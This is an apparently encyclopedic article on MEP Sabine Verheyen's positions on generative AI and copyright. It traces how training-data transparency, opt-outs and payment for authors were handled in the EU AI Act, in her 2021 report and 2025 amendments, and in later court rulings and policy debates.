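# Sabine Verheyen on generative AI, copyright and training-data transparency in the EU AI Act

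## How copyright entered the AI Act

Sabine Verheyen is a German Christian Democrat who has sat in the European Parliament since 2009 and chaired its Committee on Culture and Education (CULT) from 2019 to 2024. In those years the EU wrote its Artificial Intelligence Act, which bans some uses of AI and sets conditions for risky ones. In its final form, the Act also places duties on companies that build general-purpose AI models, the models behind chatbots and image generators. Some of those duties concern the books, songs, photographs and films that companies copy to train generative AI. Authors' organisations wanted a right to refuse such use, payment, disclosure of what companies had used, and labels on AI-generated work. Verheyen has spoken up for authors, but her committee had a smaller part in the copyright rules than its name suggests, because other committees wrote them.

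The chair of a parliamentary committee runs its meetings, has a large say in its agenda and speaks for it in public, but does not normally write its texts. For each bill, the committee appoints one member as rapporteur to draft the committee's text, and the chair has one vote, like every other member. Copyright also belongs to a different committee, Legal Affairs (JURI). A text that CULT adopted under Verheyen is therefore evidence of what its members could agree on, but it is evidence of her own view only through her vote on it.

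### How training uses copied works

A generative model is essentially a very long list of numbers. To train a text model, a developer feeds it passages, compares its prediction of each next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After billions of these adjustments, the model can write. Many image models learn by restoring pictures to which the developer has added noise. The finished model does not ordinarily contain the works as files, although it can sometimes reproduce one. But training a model on a work requires copying that work first. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which is not an EU body, finds that copying occurs when a company scrapes the web, when someone compiles, publishes or downloads a dataset, and during training.

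Under EU law, copying a protected work requires the rightsholder's permission unless an exception applies. The relevant exceptions, in the 2019 Copyright Directive, cover text and data mining, which the directive defines broadly as any automated analysis of digital text and data that yields information, for instance about patterns or trends. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research, and rightsholders cannot object. Article 4 lets anyone, including companies, mine works to which they have lawful access, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right to mine them. For online material, this reservation, usually called the opt-out, can take the form of machine-readable metadata or a clause in a website's terms.

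The default therefore favours the developer. An author who does nothing in effect allows the copying, and Article 4 provides no payment for it.

Lawyers still disagree about whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act*, a legal blog post from May 2023, the definition is broad enough to cover many training activities. The European Parliament's 2025 study, *Generative AI and Copyright*, has a section on whether such training qualifies.

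Even if it does, the opt-out is of little use to artists who don't know that their pictures are in a dataset, or will be, a problem that Wolters Kluwer treated as central. Artists can't search a dataset that its developer keeps private. The opt-out did work for Stable Diffusion, an image generator, because it was trained on a public dataset from the German non-profit LAION. Artists could use a website called HaveIBeenTrained to search the data for their pictures and have them removed from the next version's training set. By late April 2023, the company behind the site had reported more than a billion removals.

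*Has copyright caught up with the AI Act?* (2023), from the law firm Freshfields, lists other complaints from the creative industries. There was no settled way to opt out, enforcement was doubtful, and a developer could get around an opt-out by taking the same work from another database. The Commission answered that it had no plans to revise the directive, so the debate turned to other legislation. Commentators also disagreed about whether more opting out would help artists. Paul Keller, a copyright policy specialist, expected it to strengthen rightsholders' bargaining position and lead to paid licences. The critics Katharine Trendacosta and Cory Doctorow expected large media companies to make artists sign away their "training rights" for very little. A disclosure rule would not settle this disagreement about bargaining power. But on either view, authors who cannot find out what a company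 copied are in a weak position to bargain, which is why so many people could agree on demanding transparency.

### A bill without generative AI

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and sorted AI systems by their use, such as hiring, policing or marking exams. A model with no particular purpose fitted none of these categories, and Faegre Drinker's *The AI Act Progresses Ahead With Approval of Key European Parliament Committees* confirms that the initial draft did not cover such systems. The draft did not address copyright either. Freshfields found this unsurprising, since the text and data mining exception was only two years old and member states had been given those two years to put it into national law. The nearest thing to a rule on generated content was a duty to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic but false images, recordings or videos. The proposal had no rule on the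 works used to train AI systems.

Parliament gave the file jointly to the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) and Civil Liberties (LIBE) committees, with Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, as co-rapporteurs. CULT was an "associated committee", which meant closer involvement than usual, but it still produced only an opinion, a set of amendments for IMCO and LIBE to consider. The opinion's rapporteur was Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens/EFA group. CULT adopted his text on 15 June 2022 by 24 votes to none, and the roll call in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Culture and Education* (2022) lists Verheyen among those in favour.

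The 71 amendments cover subjects from education and AI literacy to biometric surveillance, employment and the environment. On culture, CULT wanted to extend the deepfake rule to texts and scripts, and to require a disclosure that was clear, timely, visible and "repetitive". It also wanted to exempt evidently artistic or fictional works, so that a feature film would not need a warning over every digital effect. Another amendment would have required providers and users of systems that recommend, distribute or rank news and cultural content to disclose the main parameters behind the selection. In the introduction, Kolaja goes further and suggests adding machine-written news and audiovisual recommendation to the list of high-risk uses, with the obligations that follow. CULT's adopted amendments to that list include neither, so the committee proposed only transparency requirements for these uses.

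Intellectual property comes up once, in CULT's proposal to add its protection, along with cultural diversity, to the rights that lawmakers weigh when they decide whether an AI system is high-risk. None of the 71 amendments deals with copyrighted training data, although the people Kolaja consulted included a professor of intellectual property law.

When CULT adopted its opinion, more than five months before ChatGPT's release, it was concerned with fakes and recommendation algorithms, so the opinion was not an early version of the later copyright rules. Verheyen had already steered a report on AI in culture through Parliament in 2021, but that is a separate text with a different standing. The unanimous vote is little evidence of how CULT would have divided over training data, since nobody had put the question to the committee. The opinion was also a small part of Parliament's work on the Act.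 Two weeks after CULT voted, IMCO and LIBE debated some 3,000 amendments, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported.

### Four weeks in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later the Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopted its position on the Act. According to *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (2023), a briefing by Parliament's research service (EPRS), the Council wanted some requirements for general-purpose AI but left the Commission to impose them later through implementing acts. Parliament was still working on its text when the public began using the new chatbots and authors began asking what material they had been trained on. Organisations of authors and performers called for safeguards on generative AI in the Act. Communia, a group that usually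 argues for looser copyright, also recommended a general transparency duty so that creators could make an informed choice about opting out.

The copyright clause first appears in a leaked draft of 14 April, the *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), which would have required makers of generative models to "document and disclose the use of training data protected under copyright law". Two weeks later Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter (2023), in *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI*, described the emerging rule as a duty to disclose any copyrighted material. By then the drafters were already softening it. The next leaked version required a public "summary" of the use of copyrighted training data, and the text that IMCO and LIBE adopted on 11 May, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions, required a "sufficiently detailed summary".

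In that text the clause is Article 28b(4)(c), part of a new article on foundation models, which Parliament defined as models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. Paragraph 4 covered providers whose foundation models were used in generative AI and companies that specialised someone else's model for that purpose. They had to meet the Act's transparency rules, so that people would know when a machine had produced the content, and build in "adequate safeguards" against illegal output. Point (c) also required them, "without prejudice to national or Union legislation on copyright", to "document and make publicly available a sufficiently detailed summary" of how they had used "training data protected under copyright law". The clause therefore left the mining exception unchanged. It gave rightsholders no new right to refuse the use of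 their work or to claim payment, but the information in the summary could help them pursue either under existing law. Breaches could cost a provider up to €10 million or 2% of annual turnover, whichever was higher.

Lawyers disliked the drafting. Wolters Kluwer said the duty would be impossible to fulfil if it meant an itemised list of protected works and their owners. Almost any text or snapshot can be original enough for protection, ownership differs from country to country, the EU has no register of works, and the data on ownership is poor. Nobody had assessed the effects of the clause, which was added at the last minute. Freshfields argued that whether an item is protected is a legal question that sometimes takes a court to answer, so a provider could easily report too much or too little. The firm also asked how public disclosure would fit with trade secrets. These objections are strong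 against an itemised list but weaker against a summary. If the clause requires only a summary, its value depends entirely on what "sufficiently detailed" means, and Parliament did not define it.

On 14 June 2023 the full Parliament adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The text was unchanged from the committees' version, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023).

### The trilogues

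Parliament, the Council and the Commission then had to agree on one text in closed negotiations called trilogues. The plenary had formally returned the file to the committees responsible for these talks, and their rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, led Parliament's team. The talks opened on the day of the plenary vote. CULT now had very little formal say. It had given its opinion a year earlier, on a bill that did not yet mention foundation models, and as a committee it had no vote on the compromise. Verheyen could press colleagues, write letters and give interviews, but she would next vote on the text in plenary, as one of some seven hundred members.

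In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper in favour of "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models, as the Inquirer reported in *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023), which had also seen the paper, wrote that the codes would replace prescriptive obligations and carry no sanctions at first. Authors' complaint about copyright had not prompted the proposal, but it was a serious threat to them because the copyright clause was part of Parliament's article on foundation models. If negotiators dropped that article, the summary could easily be lost too.

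According to Mangin's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*, about fifteen associations from across Europe, representing journalists, songwriters, scriptwriters and literary translators, urged the negotiators on 23 November to "put transparency back at the heart" of the Act. They wanted more than Parliament had voted for. Companies would have to prove that they had trained their AI in compliance with copyright and data protection law, and keep records of the protected content they used. The signatories argued that without these obligations, the protections in the Copyright Directive did not have "the slightest chance to work". They also asked for visible or audible labels on generated content and rejected broad exceptions.

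Five days later the Council presidency sent the governments' ambassadors a compromise. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) kept binding rules for models, now called "general-purpose AI models", but described the obligations as "very limited" and left much of the detail to codes of practice. Three of its points mattered to authors. Providers would need a policy to respect EU copyright law, in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. They would have to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, using a template from a new AI Office. They would also have to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable way.

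The summary now covered training content in general, whereas Article 28b(4)(c) of Parliament's text had covered only data protected by copyright. This answered the lawyers' best objection, since providers would no longer need to work out which items were protected, but it also meant that they did not have to identify those items for rightsholders in the summary. Authors gained an express reference to the opt-out, which Parliament's clause had not contained. The new text did not include the signatories' demand for proof of lawful training.

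How much the appeal contributed is unclear. In its note, the presidency describes the compromise as a merger of the Council's and Parliament's positions that took account of feedback from national delegations, and does not mention the creative organisations. Five days was also a short time to change such a text. It is more likely that the copyright provisions survived because Parliament insisted on having rules for models at all, and creators' lobbying probably had its main effect in the spring, when the clause was first added.

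The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, according to the chronology of European Sources Online. Article 53(1)(c) and (d) of the adopted Act require the copyright policy and the summary, and Article 50 covers the marking of generated content. A coalition of 21 federations of authors, publishers, producers and news media welcomed Parliament's vote but called the new obligations a first step. It asked for a template for the summary detailed enough for rightsholders to enforce their rights, and asked to be directly involved in drafting it. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Four days later, Verheyen became First Vice-President of the Parliament.

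## Verheyen's own record on AI and authors' rights

Verheyen put her name to detailed proposals on AI and copyright in 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released, and again in September 2025, more than a year after the AI Act became law. There is much less evidence of her own views from the period in between, when Parliament and the Council wrote the Act's copyright rules.

### The 2021 report

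The earlier text is the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021), which CULT submitted to the plenary on 19 April 2021, two days before the Commission proposed the AI Act. It is an own-initiative report, which means Parliament did not write it in response to a bill. Once adopted by the plenary, such a report becomes a resolution that the Commission is free to ignore. Verheyen was the rapporteur, so the text began as her draft, unlike the opinion on the AI Act that she voted for in 2022. However, other members could amend it, and four more committees, including JURI, sent opinions. The report is therefore good evidence of what she was willing to defend under her own name, but weaker evidence that she wrote any particular sentence.

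Most of its 96 paragraphs deal with schools, bias, museums and recommendation algorithms, and about ten touch on copyright. Paragraph 61 is the closest to the later dispute over training. In it, CULT asks for clarity about the terms for using protected works, such as images, music, films and databases, as "data input". The committee had therefore noticed the problem two years before the AI Act's drafters took it up. It asked the Commission to study AI's effect on the creative industries but did not propose an answer.

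Paragraph 70 leans towards developers, as CULT stresses the importance of copyright exceptions for using content as data input, notably in education and research but also in making cultural works. The report does not mention the Article 4 opt-out or propose a right for authors to refuse such use.

In 2021, CULT discussed payment only in general terms. It thought that better data on who owns which rights would help authors and performers get paid, and it asked the Commission to assess how intellectual property rights affect both AI research and the creative industries, including "fair remuneration of authors". Neither passage would make an AI developer pay anyone. The same part of the report refers to the transparency obligation in Article 19 of the Copyright Directive, which requires publishers, producers and other licensees to tell authors how they have exploited their works. That obligation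 does not concern AI training data, but CULT wanted AI used to make the reporting easier. The committee saw AI as a tool for enforcing copyright at least as much as a threat to it, and also wanted AI used to warn people who were about to infringe copyright by accident and to help rightsholders when someone did infringe.

The passages on works made with AI contain differing positions, possibly because several people drafted them. CULT suggests considering protection for "AI-generated technical and artistic creations" to encourage this form of creativity, but it also ties originality to the author's personality and warns against upsetting the balance of EU intellectual property law. It also asks the Commission to assess the "possible legal personality of AI-produced content", which is an odd request because legal personality belongs to people and organisations.

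The report is much firmer on labelling. CULT asks the Commission to require all deepfakes, and "any other realistically made synthetic videos", to carry a statement that the material is not original, and to strictly limit their use in elections. It also wants AI-generated texts in journalism "clearly identified as such". Its reasons are disinformation, democracy and trust in the press. Authors' organisations later wanted labels partly to distinguish their own work from a machine's, an argument CULT does not make in the report.

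Shortly before Parliament adopted the resolution that spring, Verheyen's political group, the Christian Democrat and conservative European People's Party (EPP) Group, quoted her in a press release, *Regulated Artificial Intelligence is the future of education and culture* (2021). She calls AI "a good servant but a bad master" and talks about children with learning difficulties, virtual museum visits and filter bubbles. She says users "must know what is behind the offer" and "transparency of algorithms and consumer choice is key!", meaning the algorithms that choose what people see. She does not mention copyright, payment or training data, so the line is not an early demand for training-data disclosure.

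### The years of the negotiations

General web searches turn up no statement by Verheyen from 2023 or 2024 on generative AI and authors' rights, including consent, payment, disclosure or labelling. This is only weak evidence that she was silent, because members of Parliament do much of their talking in plenary debates, committee meetings, written questions and letters, which general search engines cover badly. A likely occasion for such a statement was CULT's exchange with Commissioner Thierry Breton on 24 May 2023, between the committee vote on the copyright clause and the plenary vote. Roll calls would help less, because a vote on the whole Act does not show what a member thought of one clause.

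Her committee took up generative AI in the autumn of 2023, within a much larger file on artists' working conditions. It had held a public hearing on AI in February 2020, long before the dispute over chatbots. According to the European Parliament's *Activity Report 2019-2024* (2024), CULT and the employment committee jointly asked the Commission to propose a directive on decent working conditions for artists and other cultural professionals. The directive would secure fair pay and make it easier to establish who counts as an employee. The committees also wanted a European platform on artists' social and professional situation. The rapporteur named in the report is Domènec Ruiz Devesa, a Spanish Social Democrat.

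Generative AI appears there as one of several "digital challenges" on which the committees made suggestions. The main topics in the negotiations were the legal basis, the type of law, whether to include sport and entertainment, and whether to attach social conditions to EU funding. Parliament adopted the resolution on 21 November 2023, two days before the creative associations appealed to the AI Act's negotiators. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the resolution mainly asked for a new law on working conditions, which the Commission would have had to propose separately. Verheyen was chair, but the file was Ruiz Devesa's and should not be read as a statement by Verheyen.

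Verheyen wrote the foreword to the CULT committee's activity report, which the committee's secretariat finished in March 2024, the month in which Parliament endorsed the AI Act. She looks back on the pandemic, the war in Ukraine, the European Year of Youth and bigger budgets for culture and education. She lists Erasmus+, Creative Europe and the European Media Freedom Act among the programmes and laws in which CULT had played "pivotal roles", but mentions neither AI nor copyright. The omission is weak evidence of her opinions, because a two-page farewell has little room for policy detail and other committees were mainly responsible for both subjects. It does suggest that she did not count the AI Act among her committee's main achievements.

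### The 2025 amendments

Her most detailed positions date from after the Act. In 2025 JURI was preparing an own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI, with Axel Voss, another German Christian Democrat, as rapporteur. The European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), dated 16 September, shows members' amendments alongside Voss's draft. Verheyen, by then First Vice-President, signed most of hers with Voss and Daniel Buda, a Romanian member of the EPP Group. Maravillas Abadía Jover, a Spanish member of the group, joined them on some, and Verheyen signed a few with only Angelika Niebler, a German colleague. A signature shows that a member backed the wording, but not who wrote it.

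Voss's draft already treated generative AI training as outside the text and data mining exception. In Amendment 110, Voss, Buda and Verheyen state explicitly that the exceptions "are not applicable" to such training. They add that applying them would fail the three-step test in EU and international law, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. If they are right, a company that trains a model in the EU generally needs permission for each protected work it copies, even if the author has never heard of the opt-out.

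Amendment 36 specifies that copyright includes the right "to permit or forbid" copying. Amendment 87 would keep licensing voluntary, so that rightsholders could choose a licensing model or refuse to license, and a new licence would not excuse earlier copying. Amendment 209 would keep AI systems out of the EU if their training did not respect European copyright law, wherever the training took place. Amendment 215 would create a presumption that anyone who offers an AI system in the EU communicates the training works to the public. The mining exception does not cover communication to the public, so a provider could need permission even if the original copying was lawful.

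Amendment 293 contains the clearest demand for prior consent, but it protects the press and media sector and concerns uses beyond training. One is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot responds to a question by fetching articles and writing its answer from them. Such uses would require a licence and "the expressed consent of the rights holders concerned".

The amendments take different positions on training itself. Amendment 292 keeps both of the draft's options, a new copyright exception for generative AI or a wider Article 4, and adds only that the EU should legislate by regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Under either option, a developer could copy a work unless the author had opted out. In Amendment 296, the same three members write that content "must be licensed through a voluntary licensing scheme", and that developers must check a registry for which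 works they may license and which they may not use. They also want a separate opt-out, which seems unnecessary if every use needs a licence.

The members who tabled Amendments 292 and 296 may have meant 296 to describe current law and 292 to describe the law they wanted next, although they do not say so. Members also table alternatives to leave themselves room to negotiate. Verheyen clearly wanted authors to have more control than Article 4 gives them in practice. It is harder to say whether she wanted developers to ask permission before training on any protected work.

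She was also less sure of the registry than Amendment 296 suggests. In Amendment 139, she and Niebler described a central register of opt-outs as potentially "a complement to other methods". In Amendment 311, they warned that such a database might be expensive and time-consuming, and called for research into alternatives such as cryptographic watermarks.

Amendment 58 states that Article 4 does not give rightsholders fair compensation, and Amendment 80 calls licences the most important prerequisite for innovative European AI. The signatories of Amendment 119 want lawful training datasets to be based on licensing with "fair and non-waivable remuneration". Authors could not sign away non-waivable payment in a contract, which would avoid the risk that Trendacosta and Doctorow saw for training rights. Amendment 293 contains a similar right for the press.

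Voss's draft also called on the Commission to immediately impose a payment obligation on providers of general-purpose AI, to last until the reforms took effect. Amendment 258 adds one word, "complementary", to describe the obligation. This probably means that providers would pay it on top of any licence fees, but the signatories do not explain the word.

Two further amendments concern who would negotiate. Amendment 130 calls for more bargaining power for the creative sector and more centralised management of rights. Amendment 302 urges the Commission to assess whether audio and film productions need new mandatory collective management, so that people with rights in one part of a production cannot hold up a licence for the whole. Mandatory management might increase licensing income, but it conflicts with individual consent, because others could have the power to license a film score for AI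 use against the composer's wishes.

Verheyen's political group, the EPP, was split on the payment obligation. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish EPP member, proposed deleting it, as did a group of Social Democrats led by Tiemo Wölken. Abadía Jover, who had signed other amendments with Verheyen, wanted to replace it with licensing and stronger enforcement. Warborn also held that Article 4 does apply to AI training. Given these differences, statements from the EPP Group or from Voss cannot reliably fill the gap in Verheyen's record for 2023.

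**Disclosure.** The draft already called for an itemised list of every copyright-protected work used in training. Amendment 140 would extend the list to all content, protected or not, and apply the duty to developers and providers of any kind of AI. Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages, would have to identify themselves to website operators, and AI companies would have to keep records of their crawling. The signatories also deny that information about third-party content is a trade secret. In line with this, Amendment 327 removes the draft's reference to protecting trade secrets and gives rightsholders direct and unconditional access to the information.

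In Amendment 70, the signatories call for a revision of the Commission's template for the AI Act's training-data summary, along with its guidelines and the code of practice for general-purpose AI. They argue that rightsholders need detailed information to enforce copyright, but that this information need not be visible as long as it is retrievable. Together with the other two amendments, this suggests a complete list that rightsholders could query, but that the company would not necessarily publish in full. In Amendment 158, Verheyen and Niebler also supported the draft's idea that a trusted intermediary, such as the EU Intellectual Property Office, could notify rightsholders when a company had used their work. They wanted this in addition to the companies' own disclosure.

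Under Voss's draft, a provider that was not fully transparent could, "under certain conditions", face an irrebuttable presumption that it had used any relevant protected work, even if it could prove otherwise. Amendment 176 drops the conditions and extends the presumption to uses after training. Read literally, the amendment could make a provider with one gap in its records liable for works it had never copied. Wölken's group wanted to let providers rebut the presumption, which would avoid that result and still put pressure on them to keep good records.

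**Labelling.** Amendment 182 would oblige providers of AI assistants to identify the journalistic material they use. Amendment 190 calls for a visible indication of the source and, where applicable, a link to the original. Both would tell readers where information came from, but not whether a machine wrote the text. Voss's draft also has a recital on distinguishing human-made works from AI output, and other members tabled all four amendments to it.

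### Reading the amendments back

Some of these positions cannot date from the negotiations on the Act, because the template that Amendment 70 criticises did not exist until July 2025. Others could be older, but the 2021 report is a reason not to assume so. In 2021 Verheyen put her name to a text that stressed the value of copyright exceptions for data input, including in the production of cultural works. Four years later she signed one that denied that the mining exceptions covered generative AI at all. The two can be reconciled, since the earlier passage is mainly about education and research, but the emphasis has changed considerably. Her views may have hardened after ChatGPT was released, or the 2021 wording may have come from colleagues. Only a statement from the years between could show when the change came.

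Fair remuneration appears in both texts, so Verheyen's interest in authors' pay probably did not begin in 2025. The amendments show what she wanted once the Act was finished, but they are not evidence that she pressed the negotiators for a licence requirement or an itemised list in 2023. Parliament's resolution of March 2026 calls for fair payment and an itemised list, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*, but it came even later and states the position of a majority rather than hers alone.

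## Consent and payment for authors

Under the AI Act, developers do not have to ask authors before training on their works, and no one has to pay them. Article 53(1)(c) only requires model providers to respect objections that authors have already made. Verheyen asked for much more in the amendments she signed in 2025.

### The duty in Article 53(1)(c)

The provider, meaning the company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. This includes identifying and complying with rights reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive, using state-of-the-art technology where necessary. In practice, the provider must either leave a work out of its training data or get a licence if the rights are reserved. Companies that release their models as open source are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation requirements,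 but not from this duty.

If a photographer shows her pictures on her own website with a machine-readable objection, an AI company has to detect it and keep the pictures out of its training data. Without an objection, the company can copy them under the text and data mining exception (assuming the exception covers training at all) and does not have to tell her. Under a rule of prior consent, the company would need her permission first. A late objection is also of limited use, because a company cannot easily remove one person's pictures from a model it has already trained.

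Article 53 does not mention payment. A company needs a licence to use the work of an author who objects, so the author can ask for payment, but the company can also do without the work. Objecting probably helps a large newspaper archive more than a photographer whose pictures resemble thousands of others.

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the duty. Under Recital 108 of the Act, it should monitor whether the provider has a policy, without checking the training data work by work. A provider could therefore satisfy the AI Office and still have infringed someone's copyright, which the author would have to prove in a national court.

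Article 53 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### The code of practice

The Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, with a chapter on copyright. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with Article 53. Signatories promise to write and implement a copyright policy, not to get around paywalls and similar barriers when crawling the web, and to keep their crawlers away from known piracy sites. They also promise to reduce the risk that their models produce infringing output, and to give rightsholders a contact point for complaints.

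The main commitment on opt-outs is to respect robots.txt, a file website owners use to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. According to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution*, its written reply to Parliament from spring 2026, signatories must also respect other suitable machine-readable signals. At that time the Commission was still working on a list of these signals with companies and rightsholders. It was also finishing a study of a central register that would recognise works by their digital fingerprints, so that an objection could apply to every copy of a work, wherever it appeared.

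Such a register would address a weakness of robots.txt, which gives control to the website's operator rather than the author. An illustrator whose drawing appears in an online magazine cannot edit the magazine's file and has no say over sites that repost the drawing. The code's crawling commitments cover only crawlers that a company runs or has others run on its behalf. If the company downloads a dataset that others have already compiled, the duty in the Act still applies, but the code gives little guidance on how to meet it.

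Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Meta declined in July 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both remain bound by Article 53 and must show in some other way that they comply with it.

### Models trained outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where a copy is made normally governs it. Many of the models that Europeans use come from American companies, which can train them in the United States. Recital 106 of the Act is meant to prevent this from becoming an advantage. Any provider that places a model on the EU market should have the copyright policy and respect the opt-outs, wherever it made the training copies.

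Recital 106 does less than it may seem to. A recital helps courts interpret a law's articles but does not create duties itself. Recital 106 extends the duty to have a policy, and it is not clear that this also extends EU copyright law to copies made in California. GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued the American music generator Suno, and the Munich Regional Court ruled on 31 July 2026. According to the German justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, cited in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output* (Cornelißen, 2026), the court applied US law to the training that had taken place in the US. The AI Office could therefore require a company to respect European opt-outs in the same training that a German court judges under US copyright law.

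In its March 2026 resolution, the European Parliament wanted to close this gap by applying EU copyright law itself to every model offered in the EU and barring models that do not comply. Verheyen had signed a similar amendment. The Commission did not address this proposal in its reply.

### Does the exception cover generative AI?

The opt-out matters only if the mining exception covers generative training. If it does not, EU law already requires authors' consent before their work is copied.

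Axel Voss, Parliament's rapporteur for the directive, thinks the exception does not cover generative AI. In February 2025 he told the Guardian that the directive had not been conceived for it. The argument is that text mining and AI training serve different purposes. A researcher who mines ten thousand medical articles is looking for facts and correlations, and the result does not replace the articles. But a company that trains a music generator on songs gets a machine that makes more songs, which compete with the ones it copied. This competition matters for the three-step test, which Voss and Verheyen invoked in their amendments.

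Those who disagree point to the directive's definition of text and data mining, which is broad and does not exclude analysis that ends in a generative model. They can also point to the AI Act, in which Parliament and the Council required model providers to respect the opt-out in Article 4 of the directive. That requirement would be odd if Article 4 did not apply to training models. The European Commission cites recital 105 of the Act, under which providers need authorisation to mine works whose owners have opted out. By implication, they do not need it for other works.

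The AI Act is good evidence of what lawmakers assumed in 2024 but weaker evidence of what the directive meant in 2019, and no court has to follow it on that question. Voss's recollection has the same limits, since one negotiator cannot speak for everyone who voted for the text. The opposing reading is stronger on the wording alone, though his is not obviously wrong.

German courts have so far taken positions in between. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court allowed LAION to copy a photograph while building its dataset, relying on the exception for scientific research, but that case did not concern a company's commercial model. The Munich Regional Court came closer to the main question in GEMA v OpenAI, decided on 11 November 2025. GEMA had shown that simple prompts could get ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The court accepted that the general exception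 for text and data mining can cover copies made to prepare training data. But it found that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that memorised text is a copy the exception does not cover. OpenAI therefore needed a licence for the lyrics.

If higher courts agree, the companies will need permission for some works even from authors who never opted out. But authors first have to prove that a model contains their work, and as Cornelißen notes, they can usually do so only when they recognise it in the output. Models tend to memorise texts that appear many times in the training data, so this is easiest to prove for famous lyrics, which are copied on hundreds of websites, and would be much harder for a little-known poet's work.

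Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the matter for all member states. In 2025 a Hungarian court referred a suitable case to it, Like Company v Google (C-250/25), in which a press publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced content from one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked whether the chatbot's answers communicate the article to the public, whether training involves copying, and whether the mining exception covers it. The case was pending when the Commission replied to Parliament in spring 2026. Because the dispute began with a chatbot's answer, the judgment may be more useful on output than on training.

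### Parliament's resolution and the Commission's reply

Parliament adopted Voss's report on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. The adopted text was noticeably milder than his draft. The draft had placed generative training outside the mining exception, whereas Parliament only "notes the ambiguities" in how the directive applies and asks for quick clarification. Instead of the immediate payment obligation Voss had proposed, Parliament asked the Commission to "examine whether there is a possible solution" for paying rightsholders for past uses where no licensing market exists yet. Under the draft, a company with incomplete records was presumed to have used a work. Parliament made this presumption rebuttable.

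Parliament considers current law insufficient for licensing works to AI companies and wants an additional legal framework. It wants the Commission to help each creative sector set up voluntary collective licences, open to individual creators and small firms, with rightsholders free to refuse and to set their price. It opposes any scheme that would give AI companies a worldwide training licence for a flat fee. For the press, it also wants express consent to be required for uses beyond training, such as chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions.

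However, Parliament did not ask for a general rule of prior consent for training. It found the existing opt-outs "often impractical" and suggested that the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) could manage a central list of works that developers must exclude. Authors would still have to add their works to this list.

Technology companies and their trade associations, such as CCIA Europe, have defended the opt-out as a workable balance. They argue that no developer could negotiate licences for billions of web pages, and that new payments would make it more expensive to build or offer AI in Europe. The first argument is strong against individual licences but much weaker against collective licences, because one collecting society can cover a whole repertoire. The second is harder to dismiss, since even the German government, which wants AI companies to pay, warns that new rules could raise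 the price of models or limit their availability.

The European Commission welcomed the resolution but committed to very little. It said it would "explore the need for new measures" to make licensing easier and look at ways to help rightsholders enforce their rights. It was also preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the mining exceptions. In its answer on licensing, it referred to the paragraph on past uses but did not propose paying for them. On the presumption of use, it promised only to consider further ways for rightsholders to get the information they need.

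### The autumn of 2026

The Commission followed up with a targeted consultation on copyright, which had closed by late November 2026. Its work programme lists a package of laws touching on copyright for the second quarter of 2027, according to Cornelißen, so the EU is unlikely to have binding rules on payment before 2028.

Several governments have tried to influence that package. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported the eleven countries' call for legislation on 17 November. Three days later, at a meeting of culture ministers in Brussels, fifteen states including France, Poland and Spain backed an initiative by the German culture minister, Wolfram Weimer (Hesse, *KI und Urheberrecht*, 2026). Thirteen governments made a further appeal on 3 December, again at Germany's initiative. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) describes it as a call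 to revise copyright law so that AI companies have to pay creators. Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) describes it more cautiously, as a request that the Commission consider a statutory right to payment for creators whose works are used to develop AI. Thirteen governments could not pass such a law in the Council, which normally needs fifteen states with 65% of the EU's population, but they are enough to make it awkward for the Commission to leave payment out of its proposal.

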